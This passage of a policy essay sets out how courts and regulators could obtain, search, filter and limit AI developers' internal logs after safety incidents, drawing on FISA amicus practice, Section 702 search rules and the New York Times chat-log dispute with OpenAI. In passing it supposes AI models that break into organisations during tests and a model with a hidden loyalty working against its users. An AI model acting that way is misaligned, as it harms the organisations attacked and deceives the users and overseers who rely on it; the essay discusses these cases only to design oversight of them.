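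The FISA Court ruled against Yahoo and refused to suspend its order during the appeal. Yahoo's general counsel said the government had threatened the company with fines of $250,000 a day (The Intercept, 2014). DW's *US threatened Yahoo fines on emails* (2014) adds that the daily fine would have doubled every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed nearly $1.8 billion after ten weeks. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for obstructing an auditor, a flat million dollars a day, would come to $70 million over the same period. Yahoo gave in, so the surveillance went ahead before the appeal judges had decided whether it was lawful.

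Yahoo lost the appeal on 22 August 2008. The Court of Review held that the government needs no warrant for foreign intelligence surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad, as long as the surveillance is reasonable. Yahoo objected that no judge had approved the individual targets, but the court answered that the classified procedures served much the same purpose as naming a target in a warrant, and that the Attorney General had to find probable cause in each case. It added that Yahoo had presented "no evidence of any actual harm". Yahoo had not read the procedures, so it could hardly show that they were failing. It might well have lost even with full access, because the ruling on warrants was a point of law.

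Yahoo's lawyers raised a new privacy concern at the hearing, and their one success was that the judges told the government to notify the company promptly if the problem ever arose. The public version of the ruling does not describe the concern.

The government also used the ruling to press other internet companies, which had taken no part in the case, to comply, according to a *Washington Post* report that The Intercept cites. A redacted version of the ruling came out in January 2009, but officials released further documents from the case only in September 2014, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a new declassification review (ODNI 2014). The first developer's challenge to an order for logs could similarly settle the law for all the others, so other developers should be able to file arguments on the legal question, even if they cannot see the facts.

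### The company that won

In 2022 a company whose name is still secret challenged a directive under Section 702. The company accepted that the law covered some of its services but denied that it covered another. The law applied to phone carriers, services that let users send and receive messages, remote storage and computing services, and "any other communication service provider" with access to communications.

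In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Petition to Set Aside or Modify Directive* (2022), Judge Rudolph Contreras sided with the company, finding that the disputed service did not itself let users send or receive messages. The government argued in the alternative that the service fit the last category on the list, but he read that catch-all as covering only things similar to the items before it. When the government said it needed the company's help to get "critical foreign intelligence", he replied that if the law was too narrow, the government should go to Congress. He changed the directive to exclude the service. The government appealed and lost in 2023. ODNI's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order* gives the official summary of both rulings.

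This company had an easier case to argue than Yahoo. The dispute was over what a definition meant, and the important facts concerned the company's own business, which it knew better than the government did. The government did not contest its sworn description of the service. The company also saw more than Yahoo did, including a redacted copy of the ruling that approved that year's surveillance. Officials released further passages after the company asked for the rest and the judge ordered the government to respond. A developer would be in much the same position if it argued that a law on "internal use" does not cover tests, but closer to Yahoo's position if it had to answer a secret tip about deleted logs.

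Contreras decided against appointing an amicus, even though the case raised a new legal question. The company already had capable lawyers, one of whom appears to have been on the court's list of amici, and Contreras had only 30 days by law to rule. His reasoning makes sense when a company's interests match those of everyone else affected, but it would be a poor rule for a dispute over logs in which the company might trade away its users' privacy.

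Congress responded in April 2024 by widening the definition to cover service providers with access to "equipment that is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026), one of the court's amici warned that this could include landlords, data centres and almost any business with a Wi-Fi network. The final text exempts places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. The law firm ZwillGen had concluded that similar wording in an earlier House bill would effectively overrule the 2022 and 2023 decisions. ZwillGen is the firm of Marc Zwillinger, who represented Yahoo and later became an amicus.

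Congress is entitled to change a law after the government loses in court, but the public rulings do not identify the service, so voters could not easily judge whether the change was proportionate. Unnamed sources said it was a data centre service, according to NCJA's *Privacy Advocates Dispute Data Center Provision in Wiretap Bill*. The wider definition lapsed with Section 702 in June 2026. If Congress revives the section, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would restore the narrower definition and have the FISA Court supervise demands for technical help.

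### When the court appoints an amicus

Under the current rules, described in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' report for 2024, a judge must appoint an amicus when an application involves a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the judge finds an appointment inappropriate. The judge may appoint one in any other case. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to the yearly Section 702 reviews, where the judge may also decline to appoint an amicus if doing so would cause undue delay.

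The FISA Court and the Court of Review rarely appoint an amicus. They made seven appointments in 2024, involving five people, and no judge found an appointment inappropriate. The FISA Court received 352 applications that year, not counting the Section 702 certifications, so at most about 2% of them had an amicus. Most applications probably raise no new legal question, but *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts* (2021), a review of the first five years, called the record "mixed at best" and identified several apparently novel cases with no amicus.

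Amici have advised on questions as varied as how long the government could keep old phone records and how it could vet immigrants, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. Amici sometimes seem to change the result. ODNI's *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* describes a highly sensitive technique that the court approved only after the government rewrote its procedures to address points raised by the judge and the amicus. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, credits amici with tighter limits on disclosing information about Americans during border vetting.

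In January 2025 the court heard from an amicus and then refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique. According to ODNI (2025), the FBI had not shown probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places or facilities it wanted to monitor. Complete refusals are unusual. There were three among 257 proposed surveillance and search applications in 2025, according to court figures cited by the Justice Department. Outsiders can't tell whether the judge would have refused without the amicus.

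The prospect of facing an amicus may also deter weak requests. emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018) reports that the government dropped three requests rather than have an amicus review them. The requests may have been weak, or officials may just not have thought them worth the delay.

An amicus has much less power than an opposing party. The judge chooses the questions and decides which documents are relevant, and the amicus cannot appeal. The Senate bill would require an appointment in many more cases, including any request to use a new technology, unless the judge found in writing that none of the listed concerns applied. Amici could ask to raise issues the judge had not mentioned. They could also ask the judge to make the government produce the documents behind its factual claims, which might have exposed some of the errors in the Page applications.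 If the judge refused an amicus's request to have the Court of Review consider a legal question, the judge would have to give written reasons.

Klein told the Senate that a 2024 change requires the court to designate a lawyer to scrutinise every application to monitor a US person and give the judge a written analysis of the evidence and its weaknesses. This review covers ordinary cases that would never qualify for an amicus, but the lawyer still works from the government's version of events.

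### The argument over a permanent opponent

A permanent advocate would read every application and argue against it, without waiting for a judge to notice a problem. A Senate bill proposed such an office in 2013. PCLOB, the watchdog that reviewed the phone records programme, recommended special advocates, with published rules for their work and published statistics on how often they sought an appeal. Congress adopted a more limited system of amici and required only an annual count of their appointments.

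The phone records case is the best argument for a permanent office. In 2006 the government presented its request as following from an earlier ruling, so the judge may not have thought he was deciding anything new. An amicus appointed only when the judge sees a new question cannot help when the judge misses one. A permanent office would also build knowledge of past cases, as the Justice Department's lawyers do.

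Judge John Bates, a former presiding judge of the FISA Court, opposed having an advocate argue against the government in a 2014 letter to Congress. He argued that an advocate who cannot talk to the target or investigate the facts would add little in routine cases. He also worried that officials would tell the court less if they faced an opponent. The first objection is a good one, and it applies equally to developers' logs. The second looks weaker since the Page case, in which officials left out a great deal even though they faced no opponent.

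Opponents of an advocate also argue that one would cause delay. With 257 proposed applications in 2025, or about five a week, a small office could read them all, but an urgent case might still lose hours. Delay should matter less for logs, because nobody can delete the records once officials have copied and sealed them. The advocate can then have the same week that the developer gets to object. As for leaks, an advocate adds one more cleared person to the agents, supervisors and lawyers who have already read the application. The bigger risk with a developer's logs is that the advocate later works for a competitor, so barring that for a couple of years would be sensible.

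Choosing the advocate can become a political fight. Fox News reported that when the FISA Court added Jennifer Daskal to its panel of amici, Republican lawmakers objected to her role in a short-lived government board on disinformation. Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a bill to give Congress a say in who serves. Giving Congress a say might increase trust in amici, but it might also exclude the people most willing to challenge the government.

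A court for developers' logs would probably hear too few cases to need a permanent office of advocates to oppose the government. A standing panel of amici would be enough if the judge had to appoint one of them for every one-sided hearing. In an emergency, a panel member on call could read the application the same day. If nobody was available in time, the judge could authorise the government to copy the logs, but wait for the amicus to respond before deciding whether it could read them.

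### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

A FISA amicus advises the court and has no client, whereas British and Canadian special advocates protect a particular person's interests. Britain created its special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Chahal v. United Kingdom* that a man facing deportation on security grounds had no effective way to contest the secret case against him. Canada adopted a similar system for immigration cases in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure without special advocates.

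The special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who can talk freely with the client before reading the secret evidence. Afterwards, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with the client unless the court or judge allows it. This rule reduces the risk that worried Posner in Daoud's case, that a cleared lawyer might accidentally reveal secrets to a client. But it also seriously limits the advocate, who may read that the client met a suspect on a certain day and be unable to simply ask where the client was.

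British judges have partly dealt with this by requiring more disclosure. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the government must tell people under control orders (restrictions such as curfews) enough about the allegations for them to give their special advocate effective instructions. If the government refused, it could not rely on the evidence.

This model would suit the sealed annex that protects an employee who gives information to the regulator. Before reading the annex, the developer's special advocate could ask the company how it stores logs, when it deletes them automatically and how it labels staged tests. The advocate could then recognise an innocent explanation that an amicus with no access to the company would miss. The developer should also get a summary of the allegation that is specific enough to answer. In Situation B, this could happen only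 after inspectors had made their copy, because the company would not know about the case until then.

### When a developer may not fight

A large developer can afford good lawyers, understands its own records and has trade secrets to protect. If it had a right to a hearing before complying with an order, it could do most of what an amicus does for the FISA Court and also correct factual errors.

Some developers may choose not to argue against the government. A company that sells to the government, or needs officials' goodwill to release its next model, might decide that contesting a request for old transcripts isn't worth the risk to that relationship. Its consent would then be weak evidence that the request was lawful. The judge should therefore appoint an amicus when a request raises a new legal question or covers other people's messages, even if the developer agrees to everything.

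In Situation D, the suspects are the leaders who would normally instruct the company's lawyers. Once secrecy ends, directors with no part in the suspected scheme should choose separate lawyers for the company. If there are no such directors, the court's amicus should raise the company's legitimate concerns, such as protecting its training methods.

### Employees and users

A developer that wants to blame an accident on one careless engineer has good reason to hand over that engineer's messages. It might also hope that the inquiry will reveal who has been talking to outsiders. Employees cannot rely on the company's lawyers to protect them, because under American law the privilege covering what employees tell those lawyers generally belongs to the company, which can waive it without the employees' consent.

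Any employee whose messages the regulator requests by name should get notice and the chance to bring a lawyer. In Situation B, the notice would come after the copying. Hundreds of other employees may appear in the same message channels, and it would be impractical for each to hire a lawyer. The court could appoint one employee advocate for all of them, who could ask the judge to limit the date range and exclude messages about medical or family matters. The developer could pay the advocate through a fund that the court controls, so that the developer would not choose the advocate or set the fee.

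Users have even less chance of speaking for themselves. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies and civil society groups about the data AI companies hold, which can include conversation histories and guesses about users based on what they typed. AI agents connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and login details. The article describes US investigators' attempt to identify a ChatGPT user from particular prompts. That request was narrow and helped solve a child safety case, but the same method could identify people who had asked about a protest or an illness.

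The Government Surveillance Reform Act would require law enforcement to get a warrant before compelling a company to disclose Americans' chatbot logs. But the Foundation for American Innovation points out that the company could still hand them over voluntarily. A user advocate would be most useful in this case, because neither the regulator nor the developer would object. The advocate could argue that test transcripts would be enough, or that the developer should remove names first. A search for people who had typed certain words should require a separate warrant.

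Users will sometimes want more disclosure. In Situation D, they may be relying on a model that works against them, so their advocate might reasonably ask the judge to let the regulator see more. The advocate's duty should therefore be to the users' interests as a whole, including their safety. Those interests will sometimes be hard to judge, because the advocate cannot ask millions of people what they prefer. Consumer and privacy groups could help by giving their views on the legal questions, without seeing anyone's messages.

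| Whose interests | Who should speak | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own lawyers, plus a special advocate for any sealed annex | Before the regulator reads the logs |
| An employee named in the request | A lawyer of the employee's choice | After any surprise copying, before the regulator reads the messages |
| Other staff | One employee advocate | Whenever a request covers staff messages |
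| Users | A user advocate with a right to appeal | Whenever a request covers product transcripts, even if the developer consents |
| An organisation that a model attacked | The organisation itself | Once the developer or regulator identifies its data in the logs |

Giving every group a lawyer for every request would be slow and expensive. In Situation A, if the regulator wanted only test transcripts, the developer and the attacked organisation would be enough. The employee advocate would join if the regulator also asked for messages about who had seen the early warnings. This scheme would not change Situation C, where investigators would use FISA and the engineer would have no advocate unless the case raised a question that called for an amicus.

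### What a technical amicus would do

Lawyers on either side may not understand the records well enough to explain them to a judge. The Senate bill would require the FISA Court to appoint an amicus with technical expertise when the government asked to use a new technology, or when a technical issue affected a legal ruling. It would also add cybersecurity and cryptography to the expertise that qualifies someone for the amicus panel. A similar panel for AI cases would need people who have run large tests of models and worked with the logs they produce.

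The technical amicus would first check what the regulator's evidence can support. If a transcript were incomplete, the amicus would tell the judge which explanations the missing pages could rule out, but leave the legal conclusion to the judge.

The amicus would next estimate how much data the regulator needs. Anthropic's first review covered only about 0.03% as many records as its later scan and missed an incident. The amicus should therefore tell the judge how many records each filter would remove and what kinds of incident the filter might hide. If the regulator planned to search by machine, the amicus could plant known examples in a sample and count how many the software found.

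When the developer is present, both sides should be able to read and question the amicus's advice. In a one-sided hearing, the court should keep the advice so that the developer can later read it, with any sensitive parts removed, and challenge it.

Neutral experts may be hard to find because most people with the right experience have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or belong to an evaluation group that depends on developers for access. The court should exclude anyone with a financial interest in the developer or a competitor and require the rest to disclose their past work. In a major case, it could appoint two experts from different backgrounds and ask them to write down where they disagree.

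## Limits on copying, searching and reusing the logs

Lawyers for the developer, its staff and its users can argue over which logs a regulator should get. Once officials have copies, the people in those logs depend on rules about what officials may read, how long they may keep it and whom they may give it to. Under FISA, these rules are called minimisation procedures. Since 2008, agencies have applied them to the large volume of data collected under Section 702, and have often broken them. Anyone writing rules for developers' logs can learn from those violations where such rules tend to fail.

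### Minimisation under FISA

FISA requires procedures "reasonably designed" to limit how much private information about US persons the government collects and keeps, and to stop it from sharing that information, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. An agency that shares a report normally has to conceal a US person's name, unless the reader needs it to understand the intelligence. But agencies can keep evidence of any crime and share it for law enforcement purposes.

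Goitein told the Senate in January 2026 that this definition is so loose that agencies have been able to write permissive rules. Under the 2025 procedures, the NSA could pass much of its unreviewed Section 702 data to the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center. All four agencies could generally keep unreviewed data for five years after the yearly certification expired, and a senior official could extend that limit. If FBI staff read an American's message and did not identify it as foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime, the limit rose from five years to 15.

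The NSA was supposed to delete Americans' information once it saw that the information had no value. But it believed that a message with no apparent value might prove useful later, and a federal watchdog found that the agency rarely deleted anything before the deadline.

A safety regulator would also be tempted to keep logs that seem useless, with some justification, because a transcript that looks dull today may matter after the next incident. A duty to delete useless records will therefore achieve little if the officials who want to keep them also decide which ones are useless. Those officials would find it much harder to argue with a fixed deletion date.

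### How the FBI searched Section 702 data

Section 702 data included foreign targets' messages with Americans, and FBI agents could search it for a particular American without a warrant. Goitein reports up to 3.4 million such searches in 2021, in systems that included Section 702 data. That number covers all such searches, not only improper ones.

Some of the searches were clearly improper, because agents looked without good reason for the messages of protesters, journalists, campaign contributors and members of Congress. From 2018 to 2024, the law also required the FBI to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in one narrow class of criminal investigations, but according to Goitein, the FBI never complied.

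The largest fall in FBI searches of Section 702 data followed a software change. Agents' searches had included that data unless agents opted out, and the FBI changed its systems so that they had to opt in. The number of searches fell to about 204,000 in 2022 and, after further changes, to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024.

Congress made the opt-in rule permanent in April 2024 and added several others, which Klein lists. FBI staff must write down a reason before they search for a US person. A lawyer must approve sensitive searches, and the deputy director must approve the most politically sensitive ones. Political appointees cannot take part. The Justice Department must audit every search within 180 days. The law also bans searches unrelated to national security.

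In October 2025 the Justice Department's Inspector General reported that the FBI had put all of these rules into practice and that auditors were finding substantially fewer improper searches. Klein takes this as proof that the reforms work. Goitein replies that the Inspector General also warned in the report against concluding that the problem was over, and that nobody counted the searches agents made with a filtering tool, which the FBI did not regard as a search tool. She also finds it implausible that the 2024 law alone cut searches by more than 90% in a year, since most of its rules were already FBI practice.

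Goitein's argument about the count is stronger, because the count can't be trusted while it omits a whole category. The Inspector General's finding still has some weight, because it concerns how often agents broke the rules in the searches that auditors saw. Searches by the other three agencies rose from 4,684 in 2022 to 7,845 in 2024.

For developers' logs, the software change is the most useful precedent. An investigator's search should exclude user chats and staff messages unless the investigator selects them and gives a reason. The law should also define a search by its result, so that obtaining a list of one person's messages counts as a search whether the official typed a name or clicked on a filter. The FISA Court reportedly took a similar view in its unpublished ruling of March 2026.

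### When searching lawfully collected data needs a warrant

The FBI's defenders say that agents who have lawfully collected information can search it for any legitimate purpose. The criminal case against Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident of the United States, has put that argument in doubt. He was arrested in September 2011, pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. While he was in prison, the government revealed that some of its evidence came from Section 702 surveillance. He withdrew his plea, failed to get the evidence excluded, pleaded guilty again and appealed.

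The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a 2019 ruling by the federal appeals court in New York. The court held that the government could collect Americans' messages with foreign targets without a warrant, but that a later search of the stored messages for a particular American was "a separate Fourth Amendment event" and had to be reasonable in its own right. The court was also more concerned about the FBI searching the much larger stores of intelligence agencies than about an agency checking its own files, which is something like ordinary police work.

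The case went back to the trial court, which ruled in December 2024 that such a search presumptively needs a warrant. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, but the judge found that it had not explained how getting a warrant would have hindered agents who made the searches over many months. The judge still let the evidence against Hasbajrami stand because the agents had followed court-approved procedures in good faith. A second appeal was pending in March 2026. The FISA Court had reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, so the question is unsettled even for intelligence data.

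Klein opposes a warrant requirement because these searches are most useful early in an investigation, before agents have probable cause. In a case the FBI disclosed in 2024, a search linked someone in the United States to a foreign terrorist group. The FBI found that the suspect had already chosen targets, and it stopped the plot within weeks. Klein also cites the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, a Texas army base. An inquiry found that investigators had failed to check a database that held the gunman's emails with a terrorist cleric.

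These are strong examples, but they concern agents looking for an unknown danger. A regulator investigating an AI incident usually starts with a known event and can search for the model, the test and the machines involved without naming anyone, so it has less need to look up individuals at the start.

The risk that worried the appeals court does apply to developers. Suppose a regulator lawfully copies a company's message archive after an accident, and an official later searches it for an engineer who has criticised the regulator in the press. The accident would not justify that search, even though it justified the copying. A court might decline to extend *Hasbajrami* to messages on an employer's system, where people generally expect less privacy. Congress could remove that doubt by requiring a judge's approval for any search that names a person.

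### What a developer's logs mix together

Real archives rarely keep each kind of sensitive material in its own folder, so officials usually cannot copy some folders and leave the rest. Suppose an engineer posts part of a transcript in a staff channel and asks colleagues what went wrong. The transcript contains a customer's question about her divorce. A second engineer replies with the setting used to train the model, a third pastes a working password, and a company lawyer advises everyone to stop writing about the incident. Another colleague says he will look at it after his hospital appointment. The regulator needs this conversation because it proves who knew about the problem and when, but almost every line calls for a different rule.

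The lawyer's advice is probably privileged, meaning that the company can refuse to disclose it, but the privilege does not cover the underlying facts. Forwarding a transcript to a lawyer does not make it confidential legal work, though a company may argue that it does. The privilege also may not cover staff members' requests to a chatbot for legal help. According to Best Lawyers, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled in 2026 that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude.

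Trade secrets and security details need to be kept secret for different reasons and for different lengths of time. A training method is valuable mainly to competitors and may stay valuable for years. A transcript of a model breaking into a company is close to a set of instructions for repeating the attack. It is dangerous no matter who has it until the company fixes the flaw, but it may be harmless afterwards.

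### How the law treats user chats

The Stored Communications Act, which contains the preservation and backup rules for stored messages, also limits when a provider can give customers' data to the government. Depending on the data, officials need anything from a subpoena to a warrant. Congress passed the Act in 1986, so it does not mention chatbots.

Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the act covers both what users type and what the model answers, and that officials therefore need a warrant for either. Courts have treated the data passing between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though, as with an AI model, no human is at the other end.

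The federal government seems to have acted on the same view. Investigators in the child safety case obtained a warrant under the act when they sought to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts, and OpenAI produced a spreadsheet of data. Pfefferkorn cautions that the agent who applied for the warrant may just have reused a standard form. The FBI has also served a warrant on xAI for a suspect's prompts to its Grok model.

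OpenAI says it gives police the content of chats only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent", while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas. Governments have made few requests for user data so far. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* counts 71 to OpenAI in the second half of 2024.

Congress can change a statute, so the constitutional position matters too. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business, such as bank records. The Supreme Court made an exception for phone location records in *Carpenter*, and went further in June 2026.

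*Chatrie v. United States* (2026) arose from a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019. Police got a warrant requiring Google to provide location data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. A majority of the US Supreme Court held that obtaining this data was a search, even though it covered only a short period and Google's customers had turned on the location service themselves. The majority compared location history to emails, documents and photographs, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them.

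That comparison helps chatbot users, since a conversation about an illness or a marriage is much more like an email than a bank record. But users choose to send each message, and the company's system has to process it to reply. A chatbot prompt also resembles a search query, and Fallon, a lawyer writing about the decision, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had found that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. The law firm Perkins Coie describes chats' Fourth Amendment status as an open question.

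The Supreme Court also left open whether the Virginia warrant was valid. It returned that question to the appeals court, according to NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association, and two justices would have struck the warrant down. Even so, the police's method is worth copying. Google first supplied records without names. Officers then narrowed the list and asked for more data on fewer phones, and Google identified three people only at the end. A regulator that had to examine product transcripts could follow the same steps, and would often not need the names.

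Congress should assume that user chats have full protection. The government could then obtain test transcripts with an order based on relevance, or on reasonable grounds to believe an incident occurred, but would need a warrant for customers' conversations. This would restrict most inquiries very little, because the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened in tests.

### The New York Times case against OpenAI

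Judges in an open lawsuit have already had to decide how outsiders should handle a developer's logs. *The New York Times* and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, claiming that ChatGPT could reproduce their articles. In May 2024 they asked for chat logs related to their work. The dispute over the logs lasted more than two years and raised most of the problems a regulator would face.

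#### Keeping the logs

In 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had chosen to erase. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place that June.

OpenAI's ongoing duty under the preservation order ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the two sides, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*, 2025). MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that the agreement excluded data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that OpenAI had to go on saving the output of certain agreed accounts.

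The preservation order in the copyright case protected evidence but reduced the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Someone who deleted a conversation about her health had no way of knowing that it would be kept because of the case. A preservation order after an AI incident should name the test runs, systems and dates, and leave out product chats unless the incident involved them.

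#### Choosing a sample

OpenAI compresses old chats and said it could not search them without first decompressing billions of them. OpenAI and the news organisations therefore looked for a sample. The news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI began removing names and other identifying details from these.

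In October 2025 the news organisations asked for the entire sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search it and hand over only the chats related to their articles. The news organisations themselves estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the conversations, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant. OpenAI (2025) argued in a brief that the rest were private conversations with no bearing on the case, and that people use ChatGPT for things like writing intimate letters and asking about their immigration status.

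Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats in November 2025, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judges relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny part of OpenAI's tens of billions of stored chats, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the material. They also found that chats unrelated to the articles could be relevant, because OpenAI's fair use defence depended partly on how people normally use ChatGPT. Stein found no rule requiring Wang to choose the least intrusive method.

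The judges' point about ordinary chats also applies to safety inquiries. An investigator who sees only alarming transcripts cannot tell how rare they are, so a regulator needs some routine ones for comparison. It can take these from test runs, so no customer's conversation has to leave the company.

The case also illustrates the drawback of letting a company search its own logs, because the company decides what counts as a match and the other side cannot check what the search missed. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their allegations that the company deleted chat logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search their content. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, they also allege that OpenAI made the data it handed over unfit for analysis. These are one side's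 accusations, but a regulator that accepted a developer's word about what was searchable would have had no way to check it.

#### How far the safeguards would protect people from a regulator

Removing names protects people less than it seems to. For example, a chat about bankruptcy can identify the user if it shows that she is the only vet in a small town. OpenAI made a similar point in its brief, citing legal research on the failure of anonymisation, although the company was relying on its own removal tool to make the sample safe.

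A protective order works fairly well between private parties, because a newspaper that misused the chats would face the judge in its own case. A newspaper also has little use for a stranger's confession to tax fraud, whereas the government can prosecute the stranger, refuse her a visa or take away her benefits. Stein reasoned that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. But his ruling is weak support for giving a government agency the same 20 million chats, because he was deciding what one company must give another in a lawsuit, and he wrote before *Chatrie*.

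### Who else would want the logs

Prosecutors are the most obvious other users of the logs. If applied to the logs, FISA's exception for evidence of crime would let a regulator give prosecutors anything incriminating it found, whether or not it concerned AI. When the FISA Court approved a new Section 702 certification on drug trafficking in 2025, it acknowledged that the government would be more likely to collect evidence of ordinary crime without a warrant, find it by searching for an American, and use it for law enforcement.

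The FRONTIER Act would not prevent this kind of reuse either. Engineers who expected prosecutors to read everything would write less down, and later investigators would have poorer records.

An intelligence agency that breaks into foreign networks would value a transcript in which a model discovers a new way into a widely used program. The regulator would want the flaw repaired at once, while the agency might prefer to leave it open and exploit it. The regulator should not be free to hand over such a transcript quietly and delay the repair.

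Logs could also reach a developer's competitors or customers. The federal government buys AI models, so an official choosing between two suppliers might want to see one supplier's private failure records. Without comparable records from the other, the official might choose the other supplier's model even if it was no safer. If a fault puts customers at risk, the regulator should warn all of them in the same terms.

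The regulator will probably need AI to read hundreds of thousands of transcripts. If it uses a commercial model through the maker's servers, it will be sending one developer's secrets to a rival, so it should run the model on isolated machines.

#### The ruling on the Pentagon and Anthropic

In August 2026 a court ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic in their dispute over how the government could use the company's models. The ruling is directly relevant to who should be allowed to receive developers' internal logs, although access to logs was not at issue in the case.

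The restrictions have to apply to every department that receives the logs, not only to the regulator. A safety agency might follow the rules itself and still pass a file to a department that is in a dispute with the developer. Any large company's logs contain embarrassing material, and an official who wanted a pretext to cancel a contract could probably find one there.

The ruling is also a reason not to rely on retaliation lawsuits. A company can sue only after the damage is done, and it normally has to prove why officials acted as they did. With a purpose limit, the developer would need to prove only that the logs went to someone not entitled to them, which is much easier than proving officials' motives.

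### A scheme for developers' logs

#### Reading the logs in a controlled place

Officials should read the logs in a secure room and take away only the passages they need. A government store of several developers' logs would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and keeping fewer copies would reduce the risk of theft.

In Situation A, the room could be at the developer's offices. The FRONTIER Act would let developers set narrow security rules for auditors, and similar rules would be reasonable here, as long as inspectors could run their own searches and take notes. In Situations B and D, the people under suspicion might watch what the inspectors looked at, so the sealed copy should go to a room the court controls.

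#### Approving searches in advance

Investigators should give the judge a written list of searches before they open the logs. For an incident like OpenAI's, the list might contain the name of the hacking test, the shared software server and the outside account, with searches limited to dates between 1 May and 31 July. A search for the word "mistake" in all staff messages would be far too broad.

Investigators will learn new names every day, and a judge cannot approve each one without badly slowing the inquiry. They could add a model, machine or file to the approved list themselves if they recorded the reason and told the judge within a few days. A search that names a person would need approval first, and a search that reaches user chats would need approval in addition to the warrant.

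The same rules should cover instructions to an AI system. An official who tells a model to "find anything worrying about the staff" has searched every message without using any search terms. The judge should see the instruction and the records it will apply to.

Search terms will miss some evidence, especially when AI agents describe their actions in unexpected words. Investigators should be able to read a small random sample of the test transcripts that their searches left out. If the sample contains evidence of the incident, they can ask the judge for a wider search.

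#### Separate filter staff

People who take no part in the inquiry should go through the selected material first and remove lawyers' advice, user chats that the order does not cover, and private matters such as the hospital appointment. It would be better if they worked for the court than for the regulator, because staff who share a manager with the investigators may come under pressure to let useful material through.

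The filter staff should keep a list of everything they remove and describe each item in general terms. If the developer claims privilege for half of its messages, the regulator can use the list to challenge the claim, and the judge can read the disputed items in private. Filter staff will sometimes see evidence of crimes unrelated to the inquiry. They should report it only if someone's life is in danger.

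#### Deletion dates

FISA's five-year limit is much too long for a safety inquiry. The regulator could have 12 months to review the copied logs, with extensions only if a judge accepts that specific records are still needed. Reviewers who find that a user chat or private message is irrelevant should delete their working copy within 30 days. Reading a record should never extend the time allowed.

Deletion can also harm the developer, which might need the full record to challenge a fine. The court should therefore keep one sealed copy until any appeal ends and destroy it 90 days later. Nobody could search that copy without a new order.

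| Material | Who reads it first | What the regulator may keep |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts | Investigators, using approved searches | Passages about the incident and a small sample for comparison |
| User chats | Filter staff, and only under a warrant | Relevant passages without names, unless the judge agrees that a name is needed |
| Staff messages | Filter staff | Messages about the incident |
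| Lawyers' advice | Filter staff, or the judge if there is a dispute | Nothing, unless the company waives privilege or the judge rejects the claim |
| Trade secrets | Investigators, in the secure room | The minimum needed to explain a finding |
| Security details | Investigators with technical training | What is needed to get the flaw fixed, until it is fixed |

#### A ban on secondary use

The law should let the regulator use the logs only to investigate the incident, enforce the safety rules and warn people at risk. Warnings could go to the organisation that a model attacked and to other developers whose systems have the same fault, without revealing how the company whose logs were used trains its models. Any other use would count as secondary use and be illegal unless an exception applied.

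One exception should cover immediate danger to life. A second should cover crimes against the inquiry, such as destroying or falsifying logs, because the regulator could not otherwise protect its evidence in Situation B. For other serious crimes, prosecutors should have to persuade a judge that they could have obtained the same records from the developer with an ordinary warrant, so that they gain nothing by going through the regulator.

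In Situation C, the rules should be flexible enough to let a safety inspector call the FBI after seeing signs that an engineer was copying weights for a foreign service. The inspector could pass on a short description of the facts, which the FBI could use to apply for a FISA order or a criminal warrant. The messages would stay with the regulator until a judge approved their release. In Situation D, prosecutors could use the same procedure to seek the training records if the hidden loyalty appeared to be a fraud on customers.

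The ban would also need its own penalty. Hasbajrami persuaded a judge that the search was unlawful, but the evidence against him stood. The statute should bar agencies from using wrongly shared logs against the developer, an employee or a user in any proceeding, even if the officials acted in good faith. The bar should also cover decisions about contracts and licences, because a government department can do a great deal of damage through these without going to court.

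## Oversight after access has been granted

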